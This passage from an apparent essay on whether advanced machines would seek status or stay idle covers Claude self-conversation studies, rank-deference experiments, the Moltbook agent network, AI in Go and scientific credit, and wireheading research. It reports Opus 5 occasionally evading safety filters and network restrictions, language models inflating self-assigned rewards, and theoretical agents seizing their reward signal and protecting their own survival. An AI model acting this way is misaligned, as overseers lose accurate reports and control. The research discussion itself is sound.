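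The copies also could not end the conversation. When Anthropic let them end it at any point, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the spiritual phase. Much of the "bliss" therefore came from making the models continue after they would have stopped.

Even when automated tests gave Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one interaction, an auditing program was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the model went from planning a criminal network to writing short religious verses. If a machine with real responsibilities did this, it would look much like the idle, contented machine described in explanations of the Fermi paradox.

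Later Claude models stopped doing this. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported on 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience. The spiritual ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations but in none from the 4.5 generation onwards.

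The newer models still didn't find much to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by sending single emoji back and forth, Sonnet in 66% of conversations and Opus in 57%. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies remained coherent but kept discussing why they couldn't end the conversation. Some pairs invented a small task or question at the start but abandoned it within a few turns. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together partway through, then continued exchanging emoji and goodbyes. Anthropic concluded that the models showed a "lack of directedness" without an outside objective.

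Two later system cards list no section on such conversations in their contents. They are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July.

Mythos Preview behaved similarly when it was not talking to another copy of itself. Anthropic's testers sent it the word "hi" over and over. After about seven puzzled replies, it usually began trying to entertain, often with a serial story about a growing cast of animals, and continued for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". The testers' messages never changed, so this decline can't be the result of two copies reinforcing each other's behaviour.

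These conversations do not show that the models prefer doing nothing. For the Opus 4 card, Anthropic also offered the model pairs of tasks and told it to do whichever it preferred. Some options were instructions to do nothing or to end the interaction. About 90% of the tasks with a positive or ambiguous impact ranked above these, while 87% of harmful tasks ranked below them. The model also preferred free-choice tasks to prescribed ones, and slightly preferred easier tasks. On this evidence it seems neither lazy nor especially ambitious, but the test was weak because working and declining each took one reply, so the model gave up almost nothing by choosing to work.

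Within a year, a striking tendency towards contentment appeared in one company's models, the Claude series, and then disappeared from their successors. Contented machines could explain the Fermi paradox only if the trait lasted for millions of years in machines from many different makers.

### Deference to a higher rank

The experiments described so far gave agents no ranks to compete for. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, tested how models respond when someone assigns them a rank. Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Berger's team told pairs of enlisted men in the US Air Force that one of the two was an officer, and had both judge whether rectangles contained more black or white. The experiment tested whether a man would change his answer more readily if he thought his partner outranked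 him.

Barkett replaced the men with language models and the rectangles with film reviews. Two models each rated the same review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Barkett then showed each model its partner's credentials and both ratings, and let it revise its own rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. In the main test, both partners were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with one labelled a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Other tests paired GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

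| Second model | Label of GPT-4.1-nano (first model) | First model defers | Second model defers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Senior | 24.1% | 59.2% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior | 37.1% | 77.6% | 40.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior | 77.1% | 74.1% | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% | −0.4 |

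When identical models were labelled "junior" and "senior", the "junior" copy deferred more than twice as often as the "senior" one, whereas copies with equal labels deferred about equally often. The results table is based on almost 500 trials per row, although the method description gives 50.

Barkett concluded that differences in ability dominate status when the models differ. The last four rows suggest that the results may instead arise because only one of the models responds to labels. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74–78% of trials whatever the labels were. Calling GPT-4.1-nano senior halved its deference, but calling it junior hardly changed it. With equal labels or none, the stronger and weaker models deferred at almost the same rate, so the difference in ability did not create a hierarchy by itself.

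The rates may also be higher in the mixed pairs simply because different models probably disagree more often, which gives each more chances to defer to the other. Two copies of one model often give similar ratings, and a model has nothing to defer to when its partner already agrees with it.

Also, the junior copies may not have been deferring to status at all. Barkett deliberately made the credentials relevant to rating reviews, so it made sense for a trainee to trust an expert, whereas Berger's men had no reason to think that an officer was better at judging rectangles. The thesis warns that status-seeking could lead AI systems to deceive, but its models could not earn a better label, so the experiment measured only how they respond to assigned ranks.

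Mythos Preview behaved in a way slightly closer to dominance when it gave work to subagents, which are other copies it directs on parts of a task. Anthropic's staff sometimes found its manner "disrespectful", with shouted commands and needless explanations of trivial things. Anthropic suggested that curt orders may be more efficient in this setting. For example, while debugging a faulty program for running several agents, the model told one subagent to be quick because it "might die", apparently meaning that it might stop running. When staff asked about such messages, the model said they were accurate but had the wrong emotional tone. It had authority over the subagents because its task required it to direct them, which is different from seeking authority.

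### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives them something close to prestige to compete for. Agents post and comment in topic-based communities and vote on one another's contributions. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), these votes count towards a public reputation score called karma, and the home page has a leaderboard based on it.

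At the time of that study, the home page listed more than 2.8 million agents and 1.5 million posts. If those figures were accurate, well over a million agents had never posted, though some may have commented. The totals don't show whether the silent agents had nothing to say or their owners had switched them off.

Moltbook is hard to interpret mainly because humans can influence what its agents do. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as having no human users in the interaction loop. But a person still sets up an agent and can tell it what to post, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions continuing disputes over whether the accounts really are agents and how much humans take part. An agent may campaign for karma because its owner wants it on the leaderboard.

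The best evidence that agents care about their scores comes from *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts drifted away from the personalities in their profiles. They also objected when others broke a community's norms. Hostile posts made later replies in the same thread more hostile, but agents rarely escalated quarrels with one another and usually stopped replying. People who post more after praise may be enjoying the attention, but this may not be true of the agents.

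*Form Without Function* (2026) found that votes on Moltbook carried little information, and that agents seldom returned one another's attention and hardly ever argued. It also tried to separate the effects of the platform's instructions to agents from those of the underlying models. Firm rules could change behaviour overnight, while mild advice had little effect. Posting volume, comment rates, spam and upvote rates all changed with the instructions. Flattery, uniform vocabulary and the sameness of the agents' identities persisted, so the study attributed these to the models.

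This may explain why agents appear to respond to upvotes. If a new instruction makes agents both post and vote more, an agent will tend to receive more upvotes and write more posts at around the same time, without one causing the other. An owner who puts more effort into an agent could produce the same pattern. In the comparison in *Form Without Function*, a habit that survives a change in the platform's rules could come from either the owners or the model, because the owners' prompts may have stayed the same.

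Even human-like patterns across the whole network don't show that the agents have social motives. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts connect the agents, much as they connect people. It suggests that the agents may be producing a thin imitation of social media or may have a social life quite unlike ours. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* also found many of the statistical regularities of human communities. Agents that seek karma could produce these regularities, but so could agents that merely write what people usually write on such sites.

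A proper test would give identical agents identical prompts and show a ranking to a random half of them, without telling them to care about it. It would also let them raise their rank by neglecting some of their work. If the agents who saw the ranking did this, they would be seeking status. To find out whether they wanted status for its own sake, researchers could repeat the test with a rank that brought no advantages.

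### What training rewards

The way developers train language models gives three reasons to be careful about predicting the motives of advanced machines from any of this behaviour.

Models first learn to predict text, most of it written by humans, including many stories and essays in which a machine wonders whether it is conscious. When a prompt tells a model that it is a free AI with no task, such musings are a likely continuation. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation of what his agents did. The same text contains trainees who listen to experts and forum users who chase votes, so models could reproduce this behaviour too. Imitation could still be harmful, because an agent that imitated an ambitious person well enough, and had the tools to act, would acquire real money and influence.

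Developers then train the model to be a useful assistant. In a typical chat, the model answers the question and writes a marker that ends its turn. People who rate its answers usually prefer one that finishes to one that rambles on, so the model learns to stop and hand the conversation back to the user. This habit, rather than satisfaction reached by considering the alternatives, may account for much of the apparent contentment. Opus 4 ended its conversations after about seven turns when it could, and Mythos Preview kept trying to say goodbye when it couldn't.

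Training on long tasks, by contrast, encourages persistence. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and earns a reward only if the agent completes it. An agent with a 1% chance of giving up at each step will finish 37% of the time, but one with a 0.1% chance will finish 90% of the time. Rewarding completed tasks therefore favours agents that rarely give up, and the effect grows with the length of the task. Developers should expect models to become more persistent as they are trained on longer tasks, whatever the models do when they have no task.

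So far this persistence seems to depend on having a task. Users told Anthropic that Mythos Preview worked best when they gave it a goal and a way to check its progress, then left it alone for a long time. But when two copies of the model talked to each other without a goal, they ended up repeating themselves more often than not. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5, when used inside the company, occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and Anthropic judged that each attempt served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

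We would expect this from the argument from instrumental goals. The same argument is a reason to take only limited comfort from agents that write poems or fall silent when nobody needs them, because people build agents to do things and will seldom leave them without a task. An agent with no ambition of its own could still compete hard for influence if its owner asked it to win an election or take over a market.

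## Machines in human contests for rank

AI programs have already lowered some people's rank, although nothing suggests that the programs wanted rank for themselves. How much a person loses depends on what others valued. People who admired a human performance can go on admiring it after a machine does better, but those who wanted the result may not care who or what produced it.

### Go and chess

In 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* recalls that he had predicted he would win, but he lost four games to one. On 19 November 2019, aged 36, he submitted his letter of retirement. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019) put his record over 24 years at 18 international and 32 domestic victories.

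Lee Sedol told Yonhap, a South Korean news agency, that he retired from professional Go because he had realised he would not be at the top even if he became number one, since there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). AlphaGo chose moves that raised its estimated chance of winning. It had no information about titles or reputations, so it took the top place from Lee without seeking it.

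According to The Jakarta Post's *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (2019), Lee was still the only person to have won a game against AlphaGo, and a later, self-taught version had beaten its predecessor 100 games to none. But Lee told Yonhap that his one win was probably caused by a bug in the program. He was judging himself against every possible player, so even his most famous victory counted for little to him.

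Lee's explanation is evidence about only one man, who may have had other reasons to retire after a long career. Other professionals kept playing Go. Shin Jin-seo, who became South Korea's top-ranked player in 2020, is famous partly for how closely his moves resemble a computer's.

Chess has had much longer to adjust. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years the best players had no realistic chance against the best programs. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) still awards the grandmaster title and holds a world championship. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human player in history in 2014. Chess.com, a website where people play one another, passed 100 million members in 2022. The pandemic and a popular television series had much to do with that growth, so it doesn't show that the programs helped chess, but the programs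 clearly didn't destroy its audience.

The arithmetic of chess ratings shows how little a machine need disturb the order among people. A player's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and K is 10 for top players. Suppose an engine rated 800 points above a grandmaster joined the list. The grandmaster's expected score would be 1/101, so a loss would cost only about 0.1 points (ignoring FIDE's special rules for very large gaps). Grandmasters could lose to the engine all year and stay in almost the same order, each one place lower. But software is easy to copy, and a thousand engines could fill the top thousand places. FIDE prevents this by rating only people.

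People keep such contests separate because they admire what a person can do with a human brain or body. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but nobody thinks less of the weightlifter. The separation also needs rules that organisers can enforce, which is why players at serious chess tournaments may not carry phones. It also helps that the winning moves have no use outside the game. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think, shows what can happen without the separation. Its international federation allows engines, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

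Even in ordinary chess, grandmasters have lost their standing as the highest authorities on whether a move is good. The champion is still the best human player, but a spectator with a phone can now check the champion's moves against an engine.

### Credit for a discovery

Scientists mostly want the answer too, and the credit usually goes to whoever publishes it first. In September 2026, a dispute over an enzyme system showed how AI can disrupt this.

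Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results of the company's biology laboratory. Its scientists asked Claude agents to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for an unknown protein and a row of short, repeating DNA sequences. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, but did not know what it does.

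The enzyme was not new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had described such an enzyme and a stretch of non-coding DNA beside it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged earlier work on the enzyme but said that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system.

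Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this within days. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, while searching for new reverse transcriptases in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. In 2023, a company he advised filed a patent covering them, with him as a co-inventor. He then studied them with his group in Copenhagen, which nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said the group had found the associated RNA molecules and protein, which Anthropic presented as Claude's key contribution, more than a year before the announcement. The group had not yet published, but Mestre had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the jumbotrons. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that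 he and others had known about Mestre's work for years.

Mestre thought the resemblance was striking, partly because jumbotrons are rare and the agents found them so quickly. Both groups had analysed the same 2022 experiment, which recorded the RNA that jumbo phages produce inside a microbe. This is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who found these genes would have a good reason to look at that experiment. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate theft. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search relied on more human knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists did not describe their exact prompts. Those prompts and the agents'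 records could show how much help Claude had, but ruling out a leak would also require checking its training data.

Anthropic, not Claude, claimed the credit on Claude's behalf. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "Claude-led discovery" and cited the finding in a speech to the UN Security Council. Anthropic sells Claude, so Claude's reputation is also the company's. Six Anthropic researchers signed the technical paper. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of them are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author once worked for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The more Anthropic credits Claude, the less credit these scientists receive for knowing where to look.

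Mestre may lose recognition whichever account is true. Even if the agents found the system independently, Anthropic announced it before he could publish. Specialists who already knew his work may still credit him, but the public first heard of the system as Claude's discovery. He told The New York Times that he was ending his projects with Claude.

Mathematicians had argued about credit earlier that month. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on when certain equations for fluids break down. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about such equations. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him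 to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", and the agents took no part in the dispute.

A machine can also raise a person's standing. Later in 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He credited Claude with crucial steps and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, two independent groups expressed "full confidence" in the proof's computer code the day after he published it. If the proof survives further scrutiny, he would become one of the most prominent mathematicians in history. He drew on years of preparation to guide Claude, so he deserves some of the credit. But mathematicians with similar preparation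 and weaker models would have had much less chance of earning it, so in this case AI shifted status towards people with access to the best machines.

People could hold research contests separate from machines, but only where they value something besides the result. Patients want a drug that works, whoever discovered it. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, as well as know that it is. Claude's attempt to write out the Riemann proof in words ran to an unreadable 250,000 pages, and Alpöge intends to write it up properly. Explaining machines' proofs could become a way for people to win admiration, at least until machines are also better at explaining them.

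### Redefining what is human

People can also respond to AI by changing what they value in themselves. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this. They listed ten human attributes that they thought people shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that they thought were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

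Santoro and Monin then divided about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the other group did. The same thing happened in a further experiment when the researchers simply told participants that AI was improving.

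The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with AI, but this didn't happen. Participants who had read about AI gave more weight to other attributes than the remaining participants did, but they considered logic just as central to human nature.

This may protect people's pride in being human without protecting anyone's rank among humans. Almost everybody has desires and can feel happy, so neither makes one person stand out from another. Humour, moral character and skill in relationships vary more, and people could compete over those. Monin thinks that employers may come to value interpersonal skills more, and that teachers and caregivers might gain respect and pay. The experiments don't test his prediction, because they measured what people considered essential to being human, and people can consider kindness essential and still pay lawyers more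 than nurses. Machines may also catch up, since chatbots already make jokes and comfort people, and anyone who relies on those abilities to feel special may have to find new ones.

### Positional goods

Even if machines made everyone rich, people could still compete for goods that are valuable because other people lack them. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in 1976. Examples include the best seat in a theatre, a degree from the most selective university and a house with a better view than the neighbours'. Producing more does not remove this kind of scarcity, since a factory that made a warm coat for everyone still could not make everyone the best-dressed person in the room.

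Rank stays scarce even when everyone gets richer. Among 100 people, only one can be first, and doubling everyone's income doesn't change the order. In a 1930 essay, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs we have regardless of what others possess from needs whose satisfaction makes us feel superior to others. He thought the economy might soon satisfy the first kind, but that the second might have no limit. He nevertheless predicted a 15-hour working week, which most people still don't have, perhaps partly because they compete for rank.

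A simple model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how such competition can absorb new wealth. Two people compete for one prize, which each values at V. If they spend x and y, the one who spends x wins with probability x/(x + y). Spending one more unit raises the expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², so it's worth spending more until this equals 1. When both people reason this way, x and y are equal, and each spends V/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize. With n people, the total is

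total spending = V × (n − 1)/n

so 100 contestants spend 99% of the prize's value. If they become ten times richer and will pay ten times as much to win, they spend ten times as much, and there is still only one winner.

The model assumes that people care as much about winning, relative to their wealth, as they did before. It also leaves out any good the spending does. Athletes entertain spectators, and mathematicians who want to be famous prove theorems that others can use. People can also start more contests so that more of them can win, although they may still disagree about which contests matter.

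### Status in a rich automated society

Positional goods are the main reason to expect people in a rich, automated society to spend much of their time competing with one another. Once machines have met most material needs, extra wealth has few other uses, but people can spend any amount of it on status. Even if 99 people in 100 preferred gardening or friendship, the rest could spend fortunes trying to outdo one another.

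The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to have more urgent things to do for a long time. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) argues that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution around AI. He predicts a surplus of meaning, with more important work than people can comfortably handle. The United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity. Cowen expects AI to take less time, but he doubts it will take only a year or two, because human decisions are slow. He thinks more leisure will come eventually, but at 64 he doesn't expect to see it unless AI extends his life.

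But much of the work Cowen describes is itself competitive. He says that if he were 18 he would feel he had to work hard to keep up with others learning to use AI. He expects enthusiasts he calls "AI maniacs" to overtake well-educated professionals who succeed by following rules. He thinks perhaps two-thirds of those professionals would lose their present position within 20 or 25 years. So his main disagreement with those who predict endless status games is over how soon useful work will run out. His forecast also depends on people continuing to do the rebuilding. If machines could design and run the new institutions better, and people let them, the leisure might come sooner.

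Cowen regards machines as rivals to intellectuals. AI systems already know more than he does, so he expects people who earn respect through knowledge to lose some of that respect. He has responded by competing where being human matters. He writes fewer books and says that he makes about two and a half times as many public appearances as before GPT-4 came out, which he calls his "war against the machine". He expects charisma and physical presence to count for more, and audiences to care that a human wrote a philosophical work or sang about her own marriage. Chess champions survived this way, but it will suit some people better than others, and a shy scholar with excellent judgement could lose out to a charming one whose judgement is worse.

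Machines might also serve as an audience. A lonely person may enjoy a chatbot's admiration, but it doesn't raise their rank, because anyone can get the same praise at any time. A machine that rated people accurately and praised only a few could matter more, as chess engines do when they show spectators how well a champion is playing, though the status would still come from the people who trusted the machine's ratings.

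People will often see machines as neither rivals nor an audience. Few accountants, for example, feel humiliated by a calculator. People are more likely to see a machine as a rival when it takes something scarce that they wanted, such as a job, credit for a discovery or other people's attention. They can refuse to admire machines, and many probably will, but refusing would not have restored Lee to the top place in his own eyes or made Mestre's announcement the first.

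Competition among people could also lead a civilisation to spread through space. The argument that rational machines would give up expansion if its main motive was prestige assumes that the machines decide. If their owners still decide, a few people who want to own more stars than anyone else could send machines to claim them, even if the machines themselves were content with what they had.

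## The machine that rewards itself and stops

Wireheading is when an agent seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what its designers meant the signal to reward. A machine that could give itself everything it wanted in this way would have no reason to outdo anyone or travel anywhere. Some people expect any sufficiently clever AI to do this and then stop, and a few have proposed it as the reason we see no other civilisation.

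### From rats to the Lebowski theorem

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds placed an electrode in a rat's brain and let the rat switch on a current by pressing a lever. He and his colleague Peter Milner reported 1,920 presses an hour, or about one every two seconds. According to The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure*, a rumour soon spread that the rats regularly starved at the lever, though none died in the original experiments. A 1971 study did seem to show that the current could make animals starve themselves. Neuroscientists have since suggested that the rats may have felt craving without pleasure. The word "wirehead" comes from a 1969 story by Larry Niven.

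Some AI programs learn from rewards, which are numbers measuring how well they have done. AI researchers call it wireheading when such a program interferes with the measurement itself. In 2016 a program learning to play a racing game found that it could collect bonus items without limit by skidding in a circle, so it never finished the course. By the definitions in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), this was reward hacking but not wireheading, because the game counted the items correctly and the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Similarly, a student who picks easy courses exploits the grading system, but would be wireheading only if they broke into the school's computer and changed the grades.

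The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked about the idea in a tweet, which *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reproduces. He was mocking Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up turning the Earth and parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's "Lebowski theorem" is that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its reward function. Filling the universe with paperclips is very hard, so the AI would change itself until it no longer cared about them, and then lounge about like the Dude, the hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had a similar idea in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, where a clever machine first works out whether doing a task is easier than getting out of it.

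Lem had also applied the idea to other civilisations. In 1964 he connected Olds's rats with modern entertainment and conjectured that technological societies might seal themselves inside virtual pleasures. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent told a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials that civilisations turn to meditation and intoxication instead of expanding. In the modern version, machines take the place of the drugged citizens: every civilisation builds AI that learns from rewards, the AI learns to trigger those rewards directly, and the civilisation goes quiet.

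Any agent that learns from rewards must receive them somehow, whatever its makers were like, so the short cut could be a common cause that overcomes the exception problem. But this explanation works only if nearly all advanced machines take the short cut and then do nothing we could see.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) works out which kinds of agent would take the short cut. Its agents are ideal reasoners. Each considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, gives each world a probability, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Nobody could build such an agent, because no computer could finish the calculation, but the model shows how an agent with a given goal would act if its reasoning weren't flawed.

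Ring and Orseau gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that can change the agent's observations before they reach it. The agent writes the program that the box runs, so it can leave its observations unchanged or replace them with anything it likes.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
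| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Not consistently, because the box can tell it nothing new |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it could earn honestly in a world with a box. Trying the box is worth at least p per step, because the reward is 1 if the box works. Not trying it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, if we generously assume that the agent could earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

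p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent uses the box once it is 67% sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent may wait until it is 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence that a box exists before trying it when its goal is far away, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If it could fake success in two steps but would need ten to achieve it, faking is worth 256 times as much, so the agent tries the box as soon as it thinks the chance that one exists is above 1 in 256.

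The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the trap because it seeks observations that it can't predict. It wrote the box's program, so the output teaches it nothing about the outside world, which the box also hides from view. It may still use the box occasionally.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard noted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that these arguments by Ring and Orseau, though formal, are not complete proofs. He also thought the knowledge-seeking agent was too specialised to help designers who want an AI to do something other than learn.

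Even one kind of agent that resists the delusion box is a problem for this explanation of the Fermi paradox, though. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes the knowledge-seeker's goal as exploring its world entirely. A machine with this goal and enough time would have good reason to send probes to other stars. It might still stay at home if telescopes told it enough, or if mathematics interested it more than planets did. Ring and Orseau's ideal agent would have no use for mathematical research, because it can already calculate anything, but a real machine could spend a very long time on it without leaving home.

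### Valuing the signal or the world

The three agents that use the box all judge their success by their own observations, so a convincing fake is as good to them as the real thing. An agent that valued states of the world would not treat the two as equal.

Omohundro gave the example of a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which keeps count of its wins in memory. It could increase the count without winning. But if it has an accurate idea of what winning a game is, it will predict that changing the count would win it no more games, and might win it fewer. It therefore has a reason to protect the counter from tampering, including its own. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what the pill would do.

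*The Lebowski Theorem*, an online post that tries to state each side of this debate fairly, offers a reply on Bach's behalf. The designers can only reward the machine when a piece of code reports a win, so the machine might care about the report and not about what the designers intended. The post adds that Bach's critics seem inconsistent, because they think it is very hard to give an AI safe goals, yet assume that the chess machine will understand "winning" well enough to reject every way of cheating.

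This last point is weaker than it looks, because a machine can avoid wireheading with any goal about the outside world, even if it isn't the one its designers intended. In a comment below the post, one reader imagines a machine that fills the universe with chessboards piled high with tiny pieces. Its designers would have failed completely, but the machine would still be active, and astronomers might well notice it.

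*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a machine could come to care about the reward signal because it can't learn from experience what its designers intended. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The machine may conclude that the sending of the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It would then have a reason to take over the sending.

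Experience fits this conclusion, but training may not produce a machine that rewards itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. It had learned to value the place where it had found both the coin and the reward, rather than either of them. Developers also usually compute rewards only during training, so a finished system may have no reward signal to seize.

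A machine that values the state of the world can still fool itself by accident. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that such a machine needs an accurate model of its surroundings, but a bad model causes simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### Models that mark their own work

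Africa and Ting tested whether training could lead language models to inflate their own rewards. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news stories in one sentence. In one version, the reward was the true score for the answer. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

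When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its grades for its summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while their true quality stayed at about 0.05. With accurate rewards and no self-grading, the quality was about 0.20. The models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on average when their grades didn't affect the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Making the grade the reward raised the inflation to about 0.92. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, about 0.20, because the right answer is clearer.

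These results show that training can produce wireheading behaviour, but they don't show that the models wanted a high reward. Training strengthens whatever output earned a reward, so a model could learn to write high grades as a habit, without learning what the grades were for. The models were also small, and each was trained for only 500 rounds.

Llama mostly stopped doing its tasks once it could grade itself, as the Lebowski theorem would suggest. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its sums right, so even in this simple test, self-reward did not always lead to idleness. Inflating a grade took no effort and didn't stop the model from doing arithmetic.

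### Why a contented machine might keep busy

Africa and Ting also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that can set its own reward to the maximum always does best by doing so. One condition is that the agent can keep doing so forever. In the real world, people might switch the machine off, its power might fail, or an asteroid might hit it. A machine that already receives the highest possible reward can improve its position only by making the reward last longer.

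Ring and Orseau examined this in the second half of their paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In their main example, the agent risks becoming a "simpleton" that does the same thing at every step and receives no reward. The reinforcement-learning agent can get the maximum reward from the delusion box as long as it keeps its code, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

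Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still think and watch what is happening outside. The box needs to fake only the reward and can let all other information through. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off because they must replace what they see. A prediction-seeker in the box can't see approaching danger, but every time it looks out, it risks seeing something it failed to predict.

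A simple calculation shows how much safety is worth to a self-rewarding machine. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 at each step. Let g be the weight that it puts on a reward one step later compared with the same reward now, and h the chance per step that something destroys it. The total value it can expect is

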